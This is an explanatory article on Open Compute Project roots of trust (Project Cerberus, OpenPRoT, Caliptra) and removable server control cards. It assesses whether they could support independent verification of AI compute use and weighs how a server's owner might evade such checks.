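# Open Compute Project roots of trust and removable control cards in data-center servers, and their use for AI compute governance

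## Server firmware, roots of trust and governance retrofits

Data-center servers contain small parts that check the machine's firmware (its low-level software), prove its identity and control its power. Server makers, chip makers and cloud companies write shared standards for these parts through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for open hardware designs. The main standards are Project Cerberus, for a separate chip that protects a server's firmware; Caliptra, for a security block that chip makers build into processors and accelerators; and DC-SCM, for a removable card that carries a server's management controller.

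The companies wrote these standards to keep attackers out of their own machines. People who work on AI governance want to use the same hardware to check how much computing power AI developers use, because laws and proposed treaties on AI increasingly depend on that figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. If AI servers already contain parts that can sign reports and cut power, those parts might make independent checks possible. But they might also be too easy for the server's owner to remove, especially if they sit on a removable card.

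### What an AI server contains

Two kinds of processor do the computing in an AI server. The main processors run the operating system and prepare the data. The accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The server also contains network cards, storage drives, fans, power supplies and switches that link the accelerators.

Almost all of these parts run firmware, the low-level software that a chip or board runs before and beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, which covers a current AI server, lists separate firmware for the GPUs and the switches between them, the network cards, the drives, the power supplies and the programmable logic on several boards, including a DC-SCM card. Replacing firmware is routine. NVIDIA estimates that updating the motherboard tray takes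 about 35 minutes if the components update in parallel and an hour and 49 minutes if they update one after another, while the GPU tray takes 11 minutes. This makes firmware the obvious place to add a function to an existing server, but also an obvious place to remove one. The chips that guard the firmware are slightly harder to update because, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, their own updates take effect only after the operator cuts mains power to the whole system.

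The main processors usually load their first firmware from flash memory, a small chip on the board that keeps its contents without power. Anyone who can write to that chip can change what the server runs the next time it starts, before any operating system or antivirus program is running to detect the change.

The other part that matters for governance is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that powers, monitors and updates a server independently of its main processors. IBM's *IPMI Overview* describes it as always on. It reads temperatures, voltages and fan speeds, resets the machine, turns it on or off, and logs faults without help from the operating system. Lenovo's *Server power features* explains that when a server has mains power but is switched off, this service processor is the only core logic still running, and it can start the rest in response to a network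 request. But this access is also a security risk. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly issued advice on hardening BMCs, the NSA called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warned that an intruder could use it to control a server while bypassing ordinary security tools. A reporting function on the BMC would also be independent of the main processors and would keep running whatever operating system the owner installed.

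### Hashes, signatures and attestation

An attacker could have altered the code that checks a device's firmware, so all checks have to start from a component that engineers assume behaves correctly, called a root of trust. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a root of trust needs care because nothing can detect its misbehavior (Regenscheid, 2017). Vendors typically either make a root of trust unchangeable or verify every change to it before installation.

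A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or settings, which the device records before they take effect. A hash function turns an input of any size into a number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same number. OCP's standard for booting calls for SHA-384, which produces 96 hexadecimal digits, or a stronger function. If the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" stands in for a firmware image, its SHA-384 hash begins ca737f10. Adding a full stop to the sentence gives a completely different hash, which begins ed892481.

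If someone edits a single instruction in the BMC's firmware so that it accepts any password, the hash also changes completely, even though the image is several million bytes long. Anyone who knows the expected value will see the mismatch, but it shows only that the image is different. A legitimate update changes the hash too, so whoever compares hashes needs a current list of good values.

A device checks a signature to confirm who approved its firmware. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature over the firmware image, and the device verifies it with the matching public key. In the simplest procedure in the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, the chip stores a hash of the signer's public key in fuses that nobody can rewrite. At power-on, code in read-only memory copies the public key and the first piece of firmware into the chip's internal memory. Copying them before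 the check prevents anyone from swapping the image between the check and its use. The code then hashes the key, compares the result with the fuses and, if they match, uses the key to verify the firmware's signature. If a check fails, the chip does not run the image and looks for another or starts a recovery. Devices must also block earlier versions, because an old version with a known vulnerability can still have a valid signature.

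OCP calls this secure boot and distinguishes it from measured boot, in which the device records the hash of whatever it loads and leaves another party, the verifier, to judge it. The verifier receives the hashes through attestation, a signed report of the device's identity and measurements, and checks the report against the values it expects. Unlike secure boot, which can block a bad image immediately, attestation doesn't block anything by itself, but the verifier can be anywhere and can belong to a different organization from the one that runs the server.

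### From the NIST guidelines to the OCP model

Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), the final version of NIST Special Publication 800-193, recommends three functions. Protection keeps firmware and critical settings intact, mainly by accepting only authentic updates. Detection finds corruption or unauthorized changes that protection did not prevent. Recovery restores a good state, for instance from a backup image in a second flash chip. Each function relies on a root of trust, and one chip may serve all three. Under the 2017 draft, a platform counts as "resilient" only if every device critical to starting and running it meets all the guidelines, because losing one such device can permanently disable the machine.

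Regenscheid distinguishes two conditions for a firmware update. It must be authentic, which usually means that the manufacturer signed it, and authorized, which usually means that the owner agreed to install it. Normally only these two parties have a say, so a regulator or treaty inspector has no role unless someone adds one.

OCP based its own security requirements on these guidelines. Facebook, Intel and the hosting company Rackspace founded the organization in 2011 to apply open-source software methods to data-center hardware, and engineers from competing firms write its specifications together. Its security group began work in 2018 and released its first requirements in 2020. The latest baseline, from January 2026, is called S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the baseline calls for a root of trust in accelerators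 as well as servers, and that Caliptra is the preferred implementation.

The Open Compute Project (OCP) arranges roots of trust on two levels. Each network card, drive, processor or accelerator has a component root of trust, which checks that part's own firmware. One platform root of trust serves the whole server, checking the main firmware and gathering evidence from the parts. OCP's *Platform Security Overview* (2021), an early draft, describes a strict version of the process. The platform root of trust holds each device in reset, requests measurements from its component root of trust, and compares them with a stored list of valid ones. It then releases the device, raises an alarm, leaves the device in reset or tries to repair it. A verifier outside the machine can later request the results from the platform root of trust.

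Looser versions of attestation are also acceptable. Some devices cannot attest while in reset, so the platform root of trust requests their attestation after they have started. In another variant, the BMC passes challenges and signed answers between the components and an outside verifier. The verifier then has to trust the BMC only to deliver the evidence, not to collect it honestly or judge it. This variant suits governance because an outside verifier would have little reason to trust a BMC under the owner's control.

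In the model described in the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust*, the system's owner alone decides which firmware is acceptable by setting the policy on whose signatures count.

### Governance retrofits

A governance retrofit gives servers that are already built or deployed a function that reports, verifies or limits AI computation. Its appeal is that it could take effect sooner than governance features inside new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take four more years to become widespread. A retrofit would reach machines that are already running, but it has to work with the hardware in them. According to Semiconductor Engineering, adding security to finished silicon is expensive and sometimes impossible.

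The mildest kind of governance retrofit is reporting. A server could send a regulator a signed account of its firmware, its accelerators and how heavily they are used. Cloud providers already log some of the relevant data for billing, including chip-hours, power draw and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that identify AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the workload.

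Export controls restrict where advanced chips may go but, as Ansari points out, provide no way of their own to detect diversion through a third country after the sale. Location checks address this gap. In one method, a reference machine at a known place sends the server a random number and times how long the server takes to sign and return it. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the server is at most 150 kilometers away, because light travels 300 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. This bound is worthless if the owner can copy the signing key to another machine near the reference machine, so such schemes rely on a root of trust that never releases its key.

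The most restrictive proposals limit how chips can be used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compliance-locked" chips that would not run forbidden workloads. A cheaper variant, which Ansari takes from an analysis by the research organization RAND, would adapt existing counters in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. These counters track arithmetic operations, and extra logic could stop the chip when it reaches a licensed maximum. Ansari rates this as the weakest of the metering designs against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

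### Protecting an owner and constraining one

The OCP standards chiefly protect a server's owner from attackers and do not cover a hostile owner. A governance rule may have to hold against the owner, who physically possesses the server and controls its keys.

Under Open Compute Project requirements for secure boot, manufacturers must not keep master unlock keys or back doors, and the customer's keys should completely replace the manufacturer's. This benefits a cloud company because no supplier can secretly install new firmware on its servers, but it also means that a regulator would have to rely on the company it regulates to decide what those servers accept.

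Suppose a company agrees to run BMC firmware that reports the power draw of its AI servers, then changes its mind. It can sign a new image without the reporting function, and the image will pass the signature check because the check only verifies that the company signed it. Attestation can reveal the change because the new image has a different hash. If the key that signs the attestation is in a chip that the company cannot open, an outside verifier will notice the new hash. The company can still unplug the network cable so that the verifier receives no attestation. The consequences for the company then depend on the law or contract behind the rule.

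The gap is wider for attacks that require physical access. The Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats v1.0* (2020) covers some of these, including plugging in a hostile USB device, clipping onto the flash chip to rewrite it, and swapping the root-of-trust chip for a fake. But it assumes that physical security will prevent anyone from altering the circuit board or replacing other components with look-alikes, and it puts interference with the traffic between chips out of scope. These choices are reasonable for a guarded data center, but physical security doesn't keep out the owner, who has tools and as much time as the job takes.

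Firmware controls can still bind whoever holds a machine. Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne (2018), in *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices*, define a firmware owner as whoever controls what firmware may run, even if that party neither bought the device nor possesses it. OCP's secure boot requirements also allow for devices that require signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, with neither able to override the other. A regulator could in principle hold such a signing key.

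It is harder to stop the holder from physically tampering with the hardware. Palmer and colleagues cite an IBM cryptographic card in a tamper-responding enclosure, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the same protection for AI chips, with an enclosure that wipes the signing key if anyone tries to open it. That would require new hardware around the accelerator, which goes well beyond a firmware update, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of major technical challenges. Ansari would accept hardware that shows evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can defeat. That lower standard is probably more realistic for servers already installed, though it works only if someone inspects them and the owner would face consequences for tampering.

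## Project Cerberus and OpenPRoT: guarding firmware from a separate chip

Project Cerberus puts a server's platform root of trust in its own microcontroller, separate from the main processors and the BMC. This chip sits on the wires between a processor and the flash chip that stores the processor's firmware. It can check the firmware before the processor starts and block changes to it while the processor runs. Microsoft designed Cerberus to protect its own cloud servers. A chip that can report a server's firmware and keep the server from starting would also suit a governance retrofit, if the owner cannot bypass it.

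### From power-on to recovery

Processors usually reach the flash chip over the Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI), a bus with only a few wires. The processor sends a command, such as "read" or "erase", with an address, and the flash chip carries out whatever command arrives. Microsoft describes Cerberus as a cryptographic microcontroller that intercepts these accesses. A guard chip also needs to control the reset line, an electrical signal that keeps a processor from running any code. Otherwise, the processor could start before the guard chip had finished checking the firmware.

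Pigweed's *Orchestrator spec and reference impl* details the sequence for OpenPRoT, an open firmware stack for guard chips. Pigweed is the Google embedded-software project that hosts the design. When power comes on, the guard chip's own firmware has to pass a check. If it fails, or if nobody has provisioned the chip yet, the chip locks, holding every component in reset and ignoring all further events.

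Otherwise the guard chip reads the first component's firmware image from flash and checks it against a signed manifest of acceptable firmware. It verifies the image's signature and its security version number, which shows whether the release is too old. The chip releases the component from reset only if both are valid. A component with its own root of trust then uses it to check the firmware again.

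Pigweed's example is a server with a BMC, a main processor and a network card. The guard chip verifies the BMC's image and releases the BMC. While the BMC runs its internal check, the guard chip reads and verifies the main processor's firmware, which saves time at startup. It then reads and verifies the network card's firmware. The card has no root of trust in this example, so this is its only check. If the card's image fails, the card stays in reset and the server starts without it.

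A bad image on the BMC or the main processor triggers recovery instead. The guard chip restores only the failed component's image from a known good copy, then verifies the whole chain again from the beginning. The guard chip locks after a set number of consecutive failures.

The processor keeps using its flash after startup, for instance to store settings, so the guard chip must also filter commands at run time. In the direct-connect layout in OpenPRoT's *Introduction*, the chip checks the command code of each transaction. Reads normally pass through to the flash. Firmware on the guard chip intercepts writes and replays them only if its policy allows. Malware that has taken over the operating system therefore cannot simply overwrite the boot firmware.

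The tutorial chapter *Project Cerberus* describes flash with a staging area for legitimate updates, alongside an active area and a recovery area. In Pigweed's design, the guard chip authenticates the staged image and either activates or discards it. A rejected update does not count as corruption, so the server keeps running its current firmware. OpenPRoT keeps two banks of firmware, and if the power fails before activation, the old image stays in use.

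A guard chip could stop a company from quietly replacing BMC firmware that reports power draw. If the manifest lists only the reporting firmware, the guard chip will not let the BMC start with any other image, and no software on the server can swap the image later. But whoever signs the manifest can add another image to it, so this protection works only if the company cannot sign a new manifest alone.

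### From Google's interposer to Azure

Google built a chip of this kind before Microsoft announced Cerberus. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, September 2017) described how Google's Titan security chip could sit on the SPI bus and protect the first code that a device loads from rewritable storage. Processor makers already offered their own protection, such as Intel's Boot Guard. McCune and Altherr objected that these features each worked only on one vendor's products, did not cover the BMC or the network card, and were too opaque for outsiders to judge. A separate chip could work alongside these features, and an attacker would then have to defeat both.

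They also contrasted Titan with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and boot measurements. A TPM is typically outside the boot path, so a machine can run without using it until some software needs a key. Titan handled every access to the boot code and could reset the board at any time and keep it in reset. Google tried Titan on the flash memory used by an Intel chipset, a BMC and a network card's microcontroller.

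Interposing also had drawbacks in the trial. Titan needed time to check each command, so the engineers slowed the bus, and the first read of the firmware took longer. Storing two copies of the firmware kept updates from delaying reboots but roughly doubled the flash space needed. On peripheral cards, the slower bus left little time to spare before the deadline for responding to the server at startup.

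Google first designed its boards to run with or without Titan, in case the chip proved slow or unreliable. It later found that this option could also let buyers of open server designs fit their own security module. McCune and Altherr saw this as a way to spread control over the root of trust more widely. It is less desirable for governance, because owners could choose a module that omits the regulator's function.

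Microsoft introduced Cerberus two months later at the Zettastructure data-center conference and offered the draft specifications to OCP. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported on November 9 that the initial blueprint covered only motherboard firmware, meaning the main processor's boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and the small startup programs for add-in cards. Microsoft hoped to extend the specification to drives, network cards and GPUs. At OCP's US summit the next year, Microsoft (2018) said it was about to contribute the hardware implementation too.

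Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, used Cerberus to enforce the integrity of BMC firmware and stop malware from persisting there, according to *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* (Russinovich and Kelly, 2022).

### Who vouches for the chip

Azure must verify that a report comes from a genuine Cerberus chip. According to *Project Cerberus*, part of Microsoft's Azure documentation, every chip has a unique cryptographic identity with a certificate chain that leads to a Microsoft certificate authority. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. The verifier follows the signatures up the chain until it reaches an authority it already trusts. Cerberus components get their identities through DICE, a scheme that derives a device's keys from a secret in the chip and the code the chip boots.

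Cerberus authenticates the server's firmware against a Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of authorized versions, and sends a measurement of the platform to Azure's Host Attestation Service. The service lets a server join the fleet and run customers' work only if the measurement is acceptable. This is a working example of making access to a computing fleet depend on firmware. However, Microsoft certifies the chip, operates the servers and judges the results. A regulator that relied on the same chain would be trusting Microsoft's account of its own machines, unless a second authority also certified the chips.

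In Microsoft's documentation, the checks also cover the server's peripherals, including network cards. Podder, Rios and colleagues (2025) note in *S-RFUP* that Cerberus can supply secure boot to devices whether or not they support it themselves. A guard chip can filter access only to the flash wired to it, so a peripheral needs either a guard chip beside its own flash or a way to send signed measurements to the platform root of trust. A guard chip on the motherboard can therefore verify the firmware of the BMC and the main processors, but for the GPUs it depends on evidence from hardware on the GPU boards.

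As of 2026, the clearest user of Cerberus is still Microsoft. Cerberus code now also runs in a newer Microsoft chip, the Azure Integrated HSM. A hardware security module (HSM) stores encryption keys and uses them without releasing them to software. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware* describes the chip's firmware as based on Cerberus and includes the Cerberus code for attestation and cryptography. Microsoft plans to install the chip in every new server in its data centers. But the HSM mainly protects customers' keys, so its presence in a server doesn't show that the server also has a Cerberus chip filtering access to its flash memory.

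Other companies, including Intel, have built similar guards. The tutorial chapter *Intel® Platform Firmware Resilience (Intel® PFR)* treats Intel's product as an implementation of either Cerberus or the NIST resiliency guidelines. The product also lets a customer lock a server before shipping, to guard against firmware changes in transit. Podder and colleagues, from Colorado State University and the firmware company AMI, added an encrypted remote update protocol to the Cerberus code.

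### OpenPRoT

Most guard chips use interfaces designed for one platform, which makes it expensive for a server maker to change suppliers. OpenPRoT is an attempt to give these chips common firmware. The project launched at OCP's global summit in October 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware organization. ABI Research describes it as driven by AMD and meant to work as a layer above Caliptra. The project aims to produce an OCP specification and an open-source implementation that runs on chips from different makers. *Hardware Targets*, an unofficial guide, lists the AST1060, a chip with four built-in filters for monitoring SPI traffic.

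OpenPRoT supports two main ways of connecting the guard chip to flash. In the direct-connect layout, all traffic between the processor and a single flash chip passes through the guard chip. To allow safe updates, the flash chip has twice the capacity the processor needs, for example 512 megabits instead of 256. The guard chip gives the processor access to one half and hides the other, then switches halves after an update. This layout suits add-in cards and crowded boards, but the extra circuitry limits bus speed, a problem Google also had with Titan.

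OpenPRoT prefers the dual-flash layout for most servers. It uses two identical flash chips and an electronic switch that the guard chip controls. The switch connects the processor directly to one flash chip at a time, while the guard chip can reach both. Because not every command passes through the guard chip in this layout, the flash needs its own write protection. Some fast connections use the flash chip's write-protect pin to carry data, so boards with those connections need flash with password protection instead.

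The firmware also helps owners give their devices a second identity. A device generates a key pair internally, and OpenPRoT checks the device's manufacturer certificate and collects a request for a new certificate. The owner signs the request, and OpenPRoT installs the resulting certificate on the device. In principle, the same procedure could install a certificate from a regulator, which would reduce reliance on a company's own authority.

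OpenPRoT would need additions before it could report AI computation. Its monitoring interface covers only security features and can read values but not control anything, and developers fix the list of sensors when they build the firmware. A verifier could use OpenPRoT to learn about a server's firmware, but not to learn how hard the server's accelerators were working.

Much of the specification is also unfinished. In August 2026 OpenPRoT still labeled it version 0.5 and a work in progress. The sections on how the guard chip and the connected devices withstand and recover from attacks contain only "TBD". The attestation chapter explains the overall architecture, but its sections on evidence formats, reference values and the verifier inside the guard chip are placeholders. Support for processors that start without a flash chip will come in a later version. Some of the code is further along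 than the specification. Pigweed already lists software for both requesting and answering attestation through SPDM, the protocol server components use to exchange certificates and measurements.

### What a physical attacker can do

A guard chip's main weakness is the wiring around it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for a root of trust inside processors and accelerators, warns that physical adversaries "with reasonable skill can bypass a discrete RoT's detection capabilities". It gives the example of an SPI interposer, which is the same kind of device as the guard chip.

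An attacker could fit a small circuit between the guard chip and the processor. At power-on, the guard chip reads the genuine image from flash, approves it and releases the processor. When the processor loads its firmware, the attacker's circuit supplies a different image. The guard chip's report would then have a valid signature and list the approved firmware, even though the processor was running different firmware. An owner could evade a reporting rule this way by leaving the reporting firmware in flash for the guard chip to measure but never running it.

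A check inside the processor is harder to defeat because it examines the code after the code has crossed the exposed wires. The tutorial on Cerberus makes this point when comparing it with Boot Guard, which can mitigate attacks on the bus but checks only the main processor's firmware. For a similar reason, CHIPS Alliance puts measurement and identity inside the chip. It still allows an outside guard chip to handle updates and recovery, reasoning that someone with physical access can easily disable those functions wherever they are located.

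Microsoft's announcement of Cerberus listed insiders with access to the hardware among the threats it helps defend against. If a technician clips a programmer onto the flash chip and rewrites its contents, the guard chip will find the change at the next start. But Cerberus doesn't protect against a technician who can insert a circuit in the right place, and Microsoft later looked for more protection. Russinovich and Kelly presented Hydra, a BMC with a root of trust inside it, because Azure wanted to restrict even administrators with physical access. They also presented Project Kirkland, which uses cryptography to secure the wires between a processor and its TPM.

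Kirkland is encouraging for retrofits because it needs only firmware updates. But it protects the link to a TPM, which can hold keys and do cryptography. An ordinary flash chip can do neither, so the same method does not work for the flash bus.

Podder and colleagues assume a tamper-proof root of trust, rely on seals during shipping, and exclude physical tampering with the device from their threat model. OpenPRoT's threat model includes physical attacks by experts with custom equipment, but OpenPRoT requires each company that builds a product with it to work out and document the defenses.

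A guard chip is still worth having for a cloud company, because most attackers never get physical access to the server. They break in through a software flaw or a stolen password, and they want their malware to survive when the owner reinstalls the operating system. By filtering writes, the guard chip keeps them from hiding malware in the firmware. It also helps if someone compromises the server that distributes updates. For that attack, Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats* recommends that trusted firmware or a dedicated root of trust verify each package, rather than let the package install itself. If a malicious update is installed anyway, the check at startup can catch it and a recovery image can replace it.

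Part of this argument also applies to governance. If the owner cannot sign a new manifest, a guard chip stops the owner from removing a reporting function from the whole fleet with an overnight software update. A company with 10,000 servers would instead have to open each one and fit a circuit in it, which takes staff and time and leaves hardware for an inspector to find. The guard chip is therefore much more useful under a regime with inspections than under one that relies on remote reports alone.

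### Adding a guard chip to an existing server

Installing a guard chip requires changes to the board's wiring, because the chip has to interrupt the SPI wires and control the reset line of each processor it protects. McCune and Altherr found that the reset wiring departed further from existing board designs than the SPI wiring did. Engineers must also confirm that the bus works at the new speed, find room for a second copy of the firmware, load the chip with keys and write a manifest for every component. AMI, which sells firmware for guard chips, says the effort "is not trivial", even for a product that runs on a ready-made programmable chip.

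If a finished board has no place for a guard chip, technicians would have to cut and rewire the connections by hand. That might be feasible for a few machines under investigation, but hardly for a whole data center.

Some boards do have a place for a separate security chip. Zaius, an OCP server board with public schematics, includes an early Titan design that authenticates the BMC's firmware. Many servers have a connector for a TPM, and OpenPRoT can run on a small card that plugs into it. The firmware flash isn't connected through that card, so the card can add a signing key but cannot filter the processor's firmware.

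Servers that already contain a guard chip are even easier to retrofit, since a new function might need only a firmware update. But the update would need a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing key would have to cooperate.

Boards that accept a DC-SCM control card are the most promising for adding new hardware, because the card can carry the guard chip, the BMC and the flash together. Converge Digest reports that a control card from the chip company Axiado fits into modular servers from the manufacturer Jabil without costly joint design work. OpenPRoT aims to standardize a connector on the control card for the guard chip. An operator could then add or upgrade the chip without replacing the rest of the card, but could remove it just as easily.

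## Caliptra: identity and measurement inside the chip

Caliptra is an open design for a component root of trust that sits inside a processor or accelerator. It gives each chip a cryptographic identity and signs reports of the firmware and settings the chip has loaded. Because it is inside the chip, it avoids the exposed wiring that weakens a separate guard chip.

An accelerator with Caliptra could prove which chip it is and which firmware it booted, even to a verifier that does not trust the rest of the server. That makes Caliptra a promising base for governance functions in future hardware. It is much less useful for servers already in use, because nobody can add Caliptra to a finished chip.

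### Shared logic, ROM and firmware

Modern processors and accelerators combine many circuits that used to be separate chips. Caliptra is one such circuit, and the chip that contains it is called the host chip. Caliptra's design has three parts. The logic includes a small processor, cryptography engines and protected storage for keys. The read-only memory (ROM) holds the first code Caliptra runs, which nobody can change after manufacture. The firmware loads at each start, and an update can replace it.

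CHIPS Alliance expects the Caliptra block to take up less than one square millimeter of a large host chip. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete version, about 62 percent of which do cryptography or handle keys.

Before Caliptra, each chip maker had its own root of trust, often proprietary. The founding companies wanted the same functions in every supplier's chips and a design that customers could inspect. CHIPS Alliance therefore intends chip makers to adopt the hardware code and firmware without modification. According to a Microsoft post, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), outside firms formally verify the design. The project also publishes its tests and their coverage. A regulator could use this material to learn what Caliptra does without relying on a manufacturer's description. The regulator would still need evidence that the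 physical chip matched the published code, since the specification doesn't cover manufacturing.

The founders also limited Caliptra to services that help power on a system or start a task. It does not handle the data that the host chip processes. It can report which firmware an accelerator started, but it cannot count the operations the accelerator performs or detect a training run.

### From version 0.5 to version 2.2

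AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra at OCP's summit in October 2022, with a version 0.5 specification. Converge Digest reported it as a joint announcement by OCP and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. OCP publishes the major revisions of the specification, and the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance maintains the source code and its documentation.

Anyone can contribute code or build Caliptra into a chip. But according to CHIPS Alliance, the four founding companies make up the project's technical committee, which settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark license. If each company has one vote, any addition to the standard that counts as a major issue needs at least three of their votes.

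The project's roadmap dates version 1.0 to February 2024, version 1.1 to September 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. Version 1.0 provided identity, measurement and attestation, and version 1.1 made the cryptography faster. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists manifest-based authorization as new in version 1.2, which lets Caliptra compare the host chip's firmware with a signed list of approved versions. Version 2.0 expanded Caliptra into a full security subsystem that can also control how the host chip starts.

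CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware code for Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025. The main additions were a key-exchange method that should resist quantum computers and OCP L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google and the storage companies Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. It keeps a drive's most sensitive keys in hardware where firmware cannot read them, and it can prove that a drive has erased its data. L.O.C.K. protects stored data and has little bearing on accelerators.

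Caliptra 2.2 adds USB 2.0 as a way to deliver firmware to the chip. CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed the version in August, before talks at OCP's October summit.

### How the chip derives its keys

Caliptra's identity starts with a secret number, different for each chip, that the manufacturer programs into the chip's fuses. The fuses store the number scrambled, and only Caliptra's hardware has the key to unscramble it. At each cold start (a start from no power), the hardware unscrambles the secret, uses it to begin the chain of keys and immediately erases the unscrambled copy.

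Caliptra derives the rest of the chain by the DICE method. At each step it combines the previous secret with a new input, using a keyed hash function called HMAC. Unlike an ordinary hash, HMAC's output also depends on a secret key, so nobody can compute it without that key. In simplified form, with S₁ as the secret that comes directly from the fuses:

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, field entropy)

S₃ = HMAC(S₂, hash of the first-stage firmware and security settings)

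S₄ = HMAC(S₃, hash of the runtime firmware)

Each secret produces a private key and a matching public key. S₁ gives the manufacturer's identity key, IDevID, which stays the same for the life of the chip. S₂ gives LDevID, an identity key that the owner can renew by programming a random value, the field entropy, into spare fuses.

The last two secrets provide keys for the two parts of Caliptra's own firmware. The first-stage firmware prepares the block and starts the runtime firmware, which serves requests from the host chip. CHIPS Alliance calls the two keys AliasFMC and AliasRT. The security settings in S₃ include whether the debug port is locked and whose owner key approved the firmware.

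A toy version shows how a change spreads. Suppose that, instead of using HMAC, the chip multiplies the previous secret by 7, adds 3 times the new input and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The fused secret is 17, the field entropy is 5, the first-stage hash is 40 and the runtime hash is 63. Then 7 × 17 + 3 × 5 = 134, which leaves a remainder of 33, so S₂ is 33.

| Change | S₁ (IDevID) | S₂ (LDevID) | S₃ (first-stage key) | S₄ (runtime key) |
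|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 33 | 48 | 20 |
| One byte of runtime firmware; its hash becomes 8 | 17 | 33 | 48 | 57 |
| One byte of first-stage firmware; its hash becomes 91 | 17 | 33 | 100 | 81 |
| New field entropy of 9 | 17 | 45 | 31 | 2 |

Changing the runtime firmware alters only the last key, while changing the first-stage firmware alters the last two. Neither change affects the chip's identity keys. Unlike the toy formula, HMAC can't feasibly be run backward to recover an earlier secret.

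Certificates link the keys in a chain. The manufacturer signs a certificate for IDevID, IDevID signs one for LDevID, LDevID signs one for the first-stage key, and the first-stage key signs one for the runtime key. The certificates for the two firmware keys contain the hashes of the firmware. A verifier can therefore follow the chain from the manufacturer's signature to identify the chip and the code Caliptra is running.

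Each stage computes the next stage's key and certificate before starting it, and doesn't pass on its own secret. This prevents firmware from misrepresenting its identity. Malicious runtime firmware would receive a key whose certificate contains its own hash. It couldn't compute the legitimate version's key without S₃.

Caliptra can derive more keys in the same way for firmware elsewhere in the host chip. An accelerator's main firmware could then have Caliptra sign its answers to a verifier without holding the private key.

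### Field entropy and the owner's identity key

The manufacturer's certificate for IDevID expires at the end of the year 9999, so it is effectively permanent. If someone copied the fused secret before the chip reached its buyer, they could impersonate the chip for as long as anyone trusted that certificate. This is possible because manufacturers may generate the secret outside the chip and then program it in. CHIPS Alliance also warns that, with version 1.0 alone, an attacker in the supply chain could submit their own key for the manufacturer to certify. Version 2.0 protects the chip's certificate request against this substitution.

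Field entropy limits the damage if someone steals the secret fused into the chip. When a new chip arrives, the owner tells it to program a random value into one of two 16-byte slots. At the next reset, the chip derives a new LDevID key, which the owner registers and uses to check the chip from then on. A thief who has the fused secret but not the random value cannot derive the new key.

The first registration is still risky because the thief can use the stolen secret to sign a forged LDevID. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects the owner to have some other assurance that the key came from the chip, such as having programmed the chip in a controlled room.

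The slots are one-time fuses, so an owner can renew LDevID at most twice. A second-hand buyer may find both slots used, although the chip's identity still works. According to CHIPS Alliance, Microsoft engineers planned to present a way around this limit at the October 2026 summit, which would refresh a chip's certificates without much extra fuse storage.

A regulator would have to choose which identity to rely on. IDevID would let it recognize an accelerator after a resale or a move abroad, but only if the manufacturer had kept the fused secret safe. LDevID gives some protection against a leak at the factory, but the regulator would have to witness the registration or trust the owner's account of it.

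### Two signatures on Caliptra's firmware

Caliptra runs its own firmware only if both the host chip's maker (the vendor) and the chip's owner have signed it. The ROM checks the signatures much as OCP's secure boot procedure does, using a hash of the vendor's keys stored in the fuses. It also rejects firmware if the vendor has revoked the key in use or if the firmware's security version number is below a counter in the fuses.

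The chip may also have fuses for the hash of the owner's keys. If the owner has programmed them, Caliptra accepts only that owner's signature. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image at each cold start and includes that key in the first-stage certificate. Another party could then sign as the owner, but a verifier would see that the key was different.

This arrangement gives an owner less control than OCP's general rule for secure boot, under which the customer's keys should completely replace the manufacturer's. If a chip maker put a reporting function into Caliptra's firmware, a cloud company could not remove it by signing its own version. The company could go back to an older version that the chip maker had signed before adding the function, unless someone had advanced the counter in the fuses. Another fuse turns the version check off, but the first-stage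 certificate records that fuse's setting, so the verifier would detect the change. The design has no place for a third signature, so a regulator would have to rely on the chip maker to refuse to sign unwanted versions, or hold the owner's key itself.

Data-center chips may stay in service for many years, and their ROM can never change. A future quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that most devices use today. Caliptra 2.x therefore signs each certificate twice, so an attacker would have to break both signatures. One is an elliptic-curve signature, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a newer method that should resist quantum computers.

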